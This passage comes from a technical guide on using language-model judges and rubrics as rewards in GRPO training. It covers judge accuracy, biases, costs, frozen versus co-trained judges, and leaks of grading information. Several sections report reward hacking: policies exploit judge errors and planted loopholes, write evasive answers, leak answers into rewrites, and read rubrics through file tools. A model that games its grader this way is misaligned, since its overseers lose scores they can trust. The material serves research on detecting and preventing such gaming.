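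| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

By agreement alone, GPT-5-mini ranks above GPT-OSS-20B on medical prompts, but it makes about 50% more false positives. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never misses a criterion that an answer meets, because it marks nearly every criterion as met.

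The false-positive figures also understate how much of the reward is unearned. If the panel would pass 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini passes 23.2% that the panel also passes and 10.3% that the panel rejects, for a total of 33.5%. Nearly a third of the credit the policy receives is therefore false. On the same assumption, the share is about 15% for GPT-OSS-120B and 56% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

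In a single GRPO update, false positives and false negatives do similar damage, since each shifts a rollout's reward by the weight of the criterion. Over many updates, however, false positives tend to multiply while false negatives tend to become rarer. When the judge wrongly passes an answer, training makes similar answers more common, so the judge repeats the mistake more often. Wrongly failing a good answer makes that kind of answer rarer, and the policy can shift towards other ways of meeting the criterion that the judge does recognise. False credit is also often easier to earn than real credit, because mentioning a dosage limit takes less skill than getting it right.

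False negatives still matter if they are consistent. A judge that rejects every dosage statement with a caveat attached will train the policy to drop caveats. For a criterion with a negative weight, the harmful error is a false negative, where the judge overlooks the flaw, as with the invented fact in the earlier four-rollout example. A developer who mixes both types of criterion should therefore count false credit directly instead of counting false positives or false negatives.

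### How well the panel agrees with experts

The reference in that comparison consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on met and unmet criteria and averages the two scores, so a grader can't do well by favouring the more common verdict.

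| Grader | Medical macro-F1 | Science macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

These scores are in the range that HealthBench and a similar professional benchmark report for agreement between human experts, so the panel is about as good a grader as a second expert. But the three members agree with each other on 95% to 97% of verdicts, which suggests that they disagree with people on some of the same verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts as well as the panel members do, so its 8% disagreement with the panel may come as much from different grading habits as from a difference in accuracy. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini is a weaker grader is firmer, because it agrees less with both the experts and the panel.

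### Repeatability

A developer can measure repeatability by sending the judge the same answers twice and counting the verdicts that change. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* on five language models released in 2026, asking each to choose the better of two answers. On everyday questions, the judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. A low temperature usually makes verdicts more repeatable, but users can't set the temperature on three of the five models.

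A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 on test-retest reliability but were also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position.

Averaging several calls doesn't solve this problem either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 2,377 school essays at least three times each. One or two calls were enough for a stable score, but on most essay sets, more calls didn't make the judges as accurate as a second trained human. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A constant difference in strictness cancels out under GRPO, but it matters if a developer sets an absolute pass mark.

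Sunkavalli also found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved the halo effect, which strengthens the case for separate calls.

### Biases that can tell rollouts apart

A judge's bias affects GRPO only if it shifts the scores of rollouts for the same prompt by different amounts. Length, formatting and tone vary between rollouts, so they deserve the most attention. The developer can take real answers from the policy, change one property while keeping the content, and see which verdicts change.

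Some verdicts change even when the judge sees an identical prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share that do. If removing the headings from an answer changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the effect of removing the headings is about 8 percentage points. They also add each feature to the better answer as well as the worse one, because padding only the worse answer would hide a judge's dislike of padding and make it look accurate.

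**Length and formatting.** Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times longer. In another, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other:

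| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two human annotators preferred Markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The sample is small, but the wide gap suggests that the judges didn't choose Markdown only because it is easier to read.

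Published results conflict on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. Those judges included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favoured the longer answers in Soumik's test. The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used naturally occurring pairs, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik varied length on purpose. Soumik's test is closer to training, where a policy can pad its answers. Newer judges may err the other way. All five of the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested judged a good answer less favourably when it was padded.

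**Confident tone.** A judge can also favor an answer because it sounds confident. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which one of two answers was reworded to sound more confident. With an ordinary judging prompt, the probability that the judge chose the reworded answer rose by 0.04 to 0.11. Of three prompting methods, the most resistant kept the shift to 0.02 or less, and the least resistant allowed up to 0.14.

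*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives a starker but much smaller example from job interviews. Llama 70B rated 7 of 11 confident interviews as showing at least basic technical competence, but only 2 of 11 hedged interviews with the same technical content. A medical model trained with such a judge could learn to leave out uncertainty that patients need to know about.

Emotional language and padding cause errors even when the right verdict is easy. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting answers this way reduced the 2026 language models' accuracy on mathematics and science questions from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop.

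Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or that of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it in pass/fail grading, using criteria that a program could check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers on criteria they had failed by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 1.3 on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 on coding tests, although its errors there were rare, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Part of the effect may be that a model which overlooks a bug when writing code overlooks it again when grading.

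On HealthBench, where the reference was a vote of five judges, self-preference skewed models' scores by up to 10 points. However, two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. In the instruction-following test, a vote among judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Changing the grading format can also help. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), structured scoring on several dimensions reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

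All the rollouts in a GRPO group come from one policy, so a judge's general leniency towards that policy's model family cancels out, but a preference for the rollouts that sound most like the judge still raises their scores relative to the rest of the group. Family bias is a bigger danger when a developer uses the judge to compare policies from different families.

**Position.** A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it is shown first or second. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first answer departed from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and some strong models did poorly, including GPT-5.4 at 8.3. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 language models' verdicts beyond what would be expected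 by chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two older judges.

Test design also affects these numbers. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.125 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Soumik found no more than 0.04 in any judge, including that one. Each of Soumik's pairs was two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. A rubric judge normally sees one answer at a time, so this bias can't arise in the same form. The order of the criteria might still influence the judge, and shuffling the criteria on a few hundred answers would test for that.

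### What the judge costs over a run

The judge grades every rollout, so small differences in price add up. With one call per answer and 2,048 answers per step, as at Los Alamos, a run of 600 steps needs about 1.23 million calls. We assume each call uses 3,000 input tokens for the prompt, answer and rubric, and 500 output tokens for the verdicts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, list the prices of a typical pair of judges. GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15:

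| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 3.69 billion tokens | $553 | $11,059 |
| Output, 0.61 billion tokens | $369 | $9,216 |
| Total for 600 steps | about $920 | about $20,300 |

Grounding can raise the cost further. A source passage of 50,000 characters, the Los Alamos limit, would add roughly 12,500 input tokens to each call and bring the totals to about $3,200 and $66,000, before any discount for repeated text.

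Yang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to score a test set every 20 steps. On the same assumptions, scoring 1,000 test answers in each of 30 rounds would cost about $500. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite expense as one reason weak judges remain common. They used frontier models only for evaluation, and their strongest training judge was the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. As a result, there is little evidence about what happens when a policy trains for hundreds of steps against one of the best judges. Results from cheaper judges suggest that a better one would be harder to exploit, but they can't show how much harder.

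Newer models offer some choices in between. Lukassen and colleagues paid $0.31 per 1,000 judgments with Claude Haiku 5.5, $2.59 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those rates, 1.23 million judgments would cost about $380, $3,200 and $8,900, but the rates are for short comparisons without a rubric.

Classifiers such as Jev cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models but are easier to mislead. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical classifier's accuracy from 99% to 42%. If the developer uses a classifier's probability as the reward, a misleading feature can raise the reward even when it isn't strong enough to change the verdict.

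### Changing the rubric after testing

Test results apply to a judge with a particular rubric, and a rubric edit that looks like a clarification can change the judge's preferences. According to *When Rubrics Backfire*, an ICLR 2026 paper, rubric edits that passed the usual validation reduced accuracy on a different set of prompts by up to 27.9 percentage points. Policies trained on the resulting labels picked up the changed preferences.

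That figure is a worst case. It comes from judging harmlessness, with rubric edits chosen to cause such a drop, according to *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same work. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. When the researchers refined the rubric only to improve results on the validation set, the main judge's accuracy elsewhere changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. An edit meant to improve the rubric is therefore unlikely to be disastrous, but validating it on one kind of prompt can't show that it is safe for another. The remedy is to keep a labelled sample from every kind of prompt in the training data and have the judge grade it again after each edit.

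Some systems have the judge write its own criteria for each answer as part of grading. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026) reports that a judge that has already read the answer tends to write criteria that favour that answer. The policy then learns to produce flashy or evasive answers that lead the judge to write such criteria. Having the judge write the criteria from the question alone made training more stable and the judge harder to fool.

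GRPO is another reason to settle the criteria first, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If the judge writes new criteria for each rollout, those rewards measure different things and the subtraction no longer makes sense. Using one set of criteria per prompt avoids this, but the set still needs checking. In a preliminary experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), models' scoring barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved significantly with a filtered selection.

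## Deciding whether to keep the judge fixed or train it

Testing a judge before training measures how well it grades the untrained policy's answers. Those answers change as the policy learns, so the developer also has to decide whether the grading should change with them. There are four main options:

1. Prompt a general model and leave it frozen for the whole run, as the Los Alamos team did.
2. Fine-tune a judge on labelled examples, then freeze it before the policy starts training.
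3. Keep the judge model fixed but let the rubric change, usually by having another model add or rewrite criteria during the run.
4. Train the judge alongside the policy, or train a critic that looks for faults in the policy's answers.

### The case for freezing

A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training. If the average reward on a set of test prompts rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy's answers must have changed. The rise could instead come from easier criteria or a more lenient judge if the rubric or the judge had also changed. With a frozen judge, the developer also doesn't need to collect data to train it, and one audit can cover the whole run because any flaw in the judge at step 1 will still be there at step 500.

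The audit has to be broad, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched human labels only 51.9% of the time.

It also helps to know which of the judge's errors the policy is likely to find, because even a serious error can stay harmless if the policy rarely triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a mathematics judge deliberately built to accept any answer that wasn't in a box, the usual format for a final answer. A policy first seeded with unboxed answers began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. Without that seeding, the policy produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw.

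Freezing also removes the danger that a jointly trained judge and policy settle on a shortcut that raises both their rewards without improving the answers. *PROVE* (2026) analyses a game in which one agent checks another's work. If a share $p$ of the work is correct, a checker that accepts everything earns $10p$ points per verdict on average, and one that rejects everything earns $10(1-p)$. Once more than half the work is correct, a checker without evidence does better by accepting. The agents in this game learned from feedback in their prompts, not weight updates, but a judge trained on similar outcomes would face the same incentive as its policy improved.

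### The case against freezing

A frozen judge makes consistent errors, which the model being trained can exploit at every step. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that using a stronger judge reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The judge can also become less accurate as the policy's answers change. Re-scoring saved answers can detect judge drift but not this loss of accuracy, because the loss doesn't change the scores of old answers. To detect it, experts have to label a fresh sample of the policy's answers.

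*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as a loss in the judge's accuracy, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. A judge can't raise this coefficient, or kappa, just by favouring the more common verdict. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was frozen, so a steady fall in the coefficient had to come from changes in the answers.

Even an accurate judge can stop being informative. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) makes this argument with a short calculation. If the policy shifts a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from answer $j$ to answer $i$, its expected score changes by

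$$\varepsilon\,\big(E(i) - E(j)\big)$$

where $E$ is the score from the judge. Early in training, a criterion such as "explains its reasoning" separates good answers from bad ones. Later, every answer may meet it, and the difference falls to zero even if one answer is still clearly better.

### How long fine-tuned judges stay accurate

The most direct evidence on lost accuracy comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They fine-tuned three open-weight models as judges, using three training recipes for each. The training data came from four older, weaker models. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The nine judges' results were:

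| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older models' answers: newer models' answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judges retrained on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judges retrained on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Questions absent from the judge's training instead of questions it had seen | −10.2 to +0.6 |

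All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers. Some of that loss may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because the judges are out of date. The second row avoids this problem by using the same test answers for both judges. There, retraining gained at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone, but 4.0 to 7.6 points with recipes that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

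A judge doesn't always need to be retrained from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training their DPO judges on newer answers, the accuracy gaps between older and newer answers shrank from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

The last row of the table matters because unfamiliar questions often reduce a judge's accuracy more than unfamiliar answers do. A developer who fine-tunes a judge should therefore include the policy's training prompts in the judge's training data.

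These results may not carry over exactly to a training run. Singh and colleagues compared different generations of models, whereas a run changes a single policy in whatever direction the judge rewards. They also didn't test general models used as judges without fine-tuning. Such a judge hasn't been fitted to one set of answers, though it may still struggle with new kinds of answer.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows policies as they train against fine-tuned, frozen judges. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason before their verdict showed severe reward hacking when a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. With reasoning judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the separate judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The sudden jump could be real improvement, but it could also mean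 that the policy had found something both judges overrate.

### Training a critic against a fixed validator

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic together with the policy. The critic reads an answer and names one likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that a program will mishandle. A fixed validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gains no reward by being lenient.

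The researchers repeated the experiments with a frozen critic to see whether training it mattered. In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Some decline is natural as bugs become rarer, but the trained critic exposed errors more often even though it was testing a better policy. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with its own tests, the policy's score rose from 91.5% before training to 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one. The trained critic's advantage amounts to about two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

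The biography results are less clear. The validator there was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia:

| Eight-sentence biographies | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random validator labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

With the frozen critic, the policy made fewer mistakes but also wrote fewer correct facts than before training. Wu and colleagues plausibly interpret this as evasion, but a reader who cares most about avoiding errors might prefer the resulting biographies. FactScore supplied both the training signal and the final score, so no independent judge confirmed the gain.

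The method's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer checks. With a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, it reached a FactScore of 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, compared with 0.867 and about 439,000 checks for a method that checked every fact.

### Training the judge before the policy

A developer can also train the rubric writer and the judge together and finish before policy training starts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, two models built from Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. Training alternates between them, and each earns a reward when the choice matches the dataset's preference label, which ties the system to real quality.

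Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on a set of benchmarks for judges, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system whose two parts were trained separately. The earlier system used only supervised fine-tuning, so the gain may come as much from reinforcement learning as from training the parts together. Updating the rubric writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model not specially trained for the task, scored 78.5%. Rubric-ARM is a good small judge, but there is still a case for prompting a stronger model instead.

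The gains carried over to policy training. After GRPO with Rubric-ARM as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed every instruction in 76.2% of prompts on the strict version of IFEval, up from 72.5%. Training with RM-R1, another fine-tuned judge, gave 73.6%. A program scores IFEval, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on a language model's grading.

### Changing the rubric under a fixed judge

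Adding criteria during training lets the developer respond to new habits in the policy's answers without training a judge. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started from human-written rubrics and used GPT-4.1-mini as the fixed judge. At each step, o3-mini compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turned the differences into about eight new criteria per prompt, such as avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". The human-written criteria stayed in the rubric as an anchor.

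They argue theoretically that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit. But the proof assumes that all the rubric's criteria are correct, so it doesn't cover bad criteria that o3-mini invents.

The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, was 55.0% with the added criteria and 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone. With a correction for answer length, the rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, so much of the gain probably reflects longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, also gave the policy trained with the added criteria a higher win rate on held-out prompts (68.2% against 62.2%). On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

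*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a policy that searches the web and writes long, cited reports. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from search results, and those criteria stay for the whole run. It then adds criteria that describe strengths and faults in the latest answers, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. GPT-4.1-mini is the fixed judge.

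Without the added criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. In a separate 500-step comparison, initial rubrics based on search results led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that a model wrote from memory. People had written or checked the benchmark rubrics, so the benchmarks were more independent than the training reward, but language models still applied those rubrics. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always go with better benchmark results.

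The gains didn't depend on a strong judge. The average score before reinforcement learning was 53.9. It rose to 58.3 after 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, as both judge and rubric writer, and to 59.6 with the GPT models in those roles.

DynamicRubric trains the rubric writer but keeps the judge frozen. For each prompt, the writer reads eight answers from the current policy and produces one set of weighted yes/no criteria, which the judge applies to all eight. This keeps scores within a GRPO group comparable, but an average reward of 0.6 may not mean the same thing at different training steps.

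The writer earns a reward for criteria that split the answers. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for it is proportional to $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, which is highest when half the answers pass. This reward doesn't depend on which answers pass, so reversing every verdict would leave it unchanged while teaching the policy to write worse answers. The writer therefore gets a second reward when its criteria rank a separate list of answers in the same order as an existing ranking.

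In one example, the task is to estimate a hurricane's angular momentum. Before training, the writer wrote criteria that checked whether each answer included step-by-step reasoning and whether it repeated the chosen letter five times. Two answers met all the criteria and tied at 15 points. After training, the criteria checked which values each answer used for mass and radius and how it calculated the rotation speed. The better answer then scored 53 and the other 24.

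In an ablation, the rubric writer's average accuracy at ranking answers was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the reward based on ranked answers, and 52.7% without the reward for splitting answers. The ranked answers add less than the theory might suggest, perhaps because a capable model already writes mostly sensible criteria, though a longer run would give it more time to start writing bad ones.

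With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, policies trained this way won 67.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 58.5% for policies trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the gap was larger, 67.1% to 54.1%. In a more direct test of co-evolution, updating the writer between two rounds of policy training led to larger gains on all four writing and chat benchmarks than keeping the old writer.

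Tencent also tested a DynamicRubric policy on live users of WeChat Search and found significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour. This is the only evidence here from real users, but because the policy was compared with the previous production model, the test can't separate the effect of a changing rubric from other improvements.

Changing the rubric also takes more compute. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains an evaluator jointly with the policy, lists about 80 judge calls per training step for its own method, 40 for the method of Rezaei and colleagues and 32 for fixed rubrics. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, training took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as a run without a reward model, compared with 2.5 times for fixed rubrics.

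### Which option to choose

The five main methods adapt different parts of the grading, but none of them trains the component that gives the final verdict while the policy is learning:

| Method | What changes | What gives the verdicts during policy training | What ties the changes to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Critic, during the run | Fixed external validator | The validator's checks |
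| Xu and colleagues | Rubric writer and judge, before the run | The trained judge, now frozen | Preference labels |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Criteria, during the run | Frozen GPT-4.1-mini | Permanent human-written criteria |
| Shao and colleagues | Criteria, during the run | Frozen GPT-4.1-mini | Search results and permanent criteria |
| *DynamicRubric* | Rubric writer, during the run | Frozen Qwen3 model | Ranked answers |

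The evidence therefore supports adapting what the judge looks for more than it supports training the judge's verdicts alongside the policy.

A frozen general model is the best starting point for most developers. It suits a fairly short run in which the judge has graded the policy's own answers accurately and experts can occasionally label a new sample. It is also the easiest choice to justify when the developer needs to compare training steps or explain a reward later.

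Fine-tuning a judge makes sense when the developer has reliable labels and general models are too expensive or too inaccurate in the field. The judge should train on recent answers from the policy. Updating it only between runs keeps the standard constant within each run, but comparing scores from different runs then requires the same care as after any change of model version.

Changing the rubric is worth the extra work when the rollouts in many groups get tied scores, or when spot checks reveal bad behavior that no criterion covers. The original criteria should stay, and the developer needs a separate test set with a fixed rubric to measure progress. Randomly dropping criteria is a simpler way to vary the reward under a fixed judge.

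If the judge is limiting the policy's improvement, *VeriFine* (2026) offers a rule for updating it during the run. The system, built for embodied reasoning tasks, uses a separate judge based on human annotations to track the policy on a fixed test set. When results on that set stop improving while the training judge's reward keeps rising, the system selects uncertain and high-impact cases from the newest policy's answers and uses them to improve the training judge. This requires people who can label new cases during the run.

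Training a critic alongside the policy is most promising when you can confirm the faults it finds without relying on another model, for example by running a program or looking up a fact. Such checks are rarely available in contract review or medical advice, so another language model would have to judge the critic's claims, and the policy could exploit that model's errors instead.

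## Keeping grading information away from the policy and the final evaluation

Leaking grading information, such as the answer key, to the policy can spoil training. Grading information can also leak into the final evaluation, for example when the training judge gives the final score. This doesn't change the policy, but it makes it hard to tell how good the policy is.

### Who should see what

A sensible default is to give the policy exactly what it will have when people use it, and to reserve everything else that helps with grading for the judge:

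| Information | Policy | Training judge | Final evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source passage | Only if users will supply it | Yes | Yes |
| Reference answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric criteria | Only requirements that a user would state | Yes | Its own criteria, or none |
| Weights | No | Only if it awards the points itself | No |
| Judge's explanations | No | It writes them | No |

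Whether to show the policy the source passage depends most on the task. At Los Alamos, the policy had to answer scientific questions from memory, so only the judge had the passage. Amazon's contract reviewer has to read the contract and the guidelines, so both the policy and the judge get them.

A word limit or a required format belongs in the prompt, since otherwise the judge penalises the policy for missing a requirement it was not given. Some methods deliberately show the policy more of the grading information. In Rubric-Scaffolded RL, which Bhattarai and colleagues mention, a checklist guides the rollouts as well as the grading. This could help a policy that rarely finds a good answer on its own, but the policy still has to learn to answer well without the checklist.

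The judge's explanations can leak the reference answer, which is easy to overlook. In the sodium bicarbonate example, a judge might write that the answer recommends the full 780 milliequivalents when the reference recommends 150. That explanation helps a developer debug the rubric, but it reveals the reference dose to the policy if the training environment passes it along for a second attempt.

### Why the judge gets an answer key

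Bhattarai and colleagues compare their judge to an examiner with an answer key. The key lets a fairly small judge check claims it couldn't verify from its own knowledge. The policy can't copy the key, so it can raise its reward only by learning to produce better answers or by fooling the judge.

Withholding the key from the policy works only if the policy can answer the question without it. The Los Alamos pipeline therefore required every question and rubric to make sense without the source document. A question such as "How many sites failed the inspection?" would break that rule. The policy could only guess, GRPO would reinforce whichever guess happened to score highest, and after many such questions the policy would probably learn to invent precise figures.

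The reference answer can reach the policy's prompt through a template error that pastes in the wrong data field. If some rollouts copy the answer and others don't, GRPO reinforces copying. Once they all copy it, their rewards tie and the group gives no training signal. Either way, the training reward looks high, but the policy fails when users ask the same kind of question without supplying the answer.

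Grading information can also leak through tools, which is less obvious, as the leaks in *Avalon-M1* showed. An agent that can read files may also find a rubric stored on the same machine. Running the judge in a separate process, with storage that the policy's tools can't reach, prevents this.

Grading information can also leak through the example answers that developers often use to fine-tune a policy before reinforcement learning. If the writer of those examples had the source passage, the policy may learn to state details it has no way of knowing. If the examples also cover the test questions, the policy may memorize the answers.

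### Inferring a hidden rubric from the rewards

Keeping the rubric secret doesn't stop the policy from learning what is in it. In the earlier medical example, rollouts A and B differed only in the dosage limit, and their rewards were 14/14 and 11/14. The difference of 3/14 is the weight of that criterion divided by the total. Bhattarai and colleagues give the general rule for a rubric with positive weights:

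$$r(y_a) - r(y_b) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,\big[z_j(y_a) - z_j(y_b)\big]$$

Here $z_j(y)$ is the share of criterion $j$'s points that answer $y$ earns, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. GRPO uses such differences to update the policy, so its answers state a dosage limit more often even though the policy never receives the criterion.

The developer wants this to happen, but the policy learns in the same way rules that nobody meant to include. The planted flaw in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* was such a rule, and the policy learned to exploit it from the judge's verdicts alone.

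Keeping grading information secret protects facts about a single prompt better than it protects general rules. If the policy learns that one patient needs 150 milliequivalents, that doesn't help with the next patient, but learning to "state a dosage limit" may raise its score on thousands of prompts. Training repeatedly on the same prompts weakens the protection even for prompt-specific facts, because the policy can memorise which answers scored well.

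Reinforcement learning may also make a model more responsive to anything it learns about its grader. OpenAI tested successive checkpoints from a training run on conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of another authority. Later checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preferences more often, while differences among the other authorities stayed small. An evaluation prompt that describes how the answer will be graded could therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

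### Detecting a leaked answer

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, where the policy itself could leak the answer. Their policy, built from Qwen3-4B, rewrites mathematics questions to make them clearer. A frozen solver model then answers the rewritten question, and the policy earns 1 point if the answer is right. The policy could cheat by working out the answer and putting it in the rewritten question.

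Their reward subtracts a penalty when the rewrite makes the correct answer much easier to predict:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y^*] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^*\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^*\mid x') + \epsilon} > \tau\right]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The original question is $x$, the rewrite is $x'$, the correct answer is $y^*$ and the solver's answer is $\hat y$. The developer sets the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, and the threshold, $\tau$, while $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

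$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^*\mid q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^*\mid q)\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose the correct answer has a perplexity of 12 after the original question and 2 after the rewrite. The ratio is 6, so a threshold of 5 would trigger the penalty.

The check needs one pass through a model for each text, which uses less compute than having a judge write a verdict. But an honest clarification also makes the right answer somewhat easier to predict. The threshold has to allow for that, so a partial hint can also pass. The rewriter improved other models' average scores by 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points, though that is the effect of the whole method, not of the penalty alone.

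A developer could use the same ratio to look for leaks to the policy, by measuring how much more predictable a tool result or error message makes the reference answer. This should work best for short answers. A medical explanation has many correct wordings, so the predictability of one of them is weaker evidence of a leak.

### Why new prompts are not an independent test

The usual protection against overfitting is to test the policy on prompts that it hasn't seen. This doesn't make the test independent if the judge and the style of rubric are the same as in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's score is the sum of three parts:

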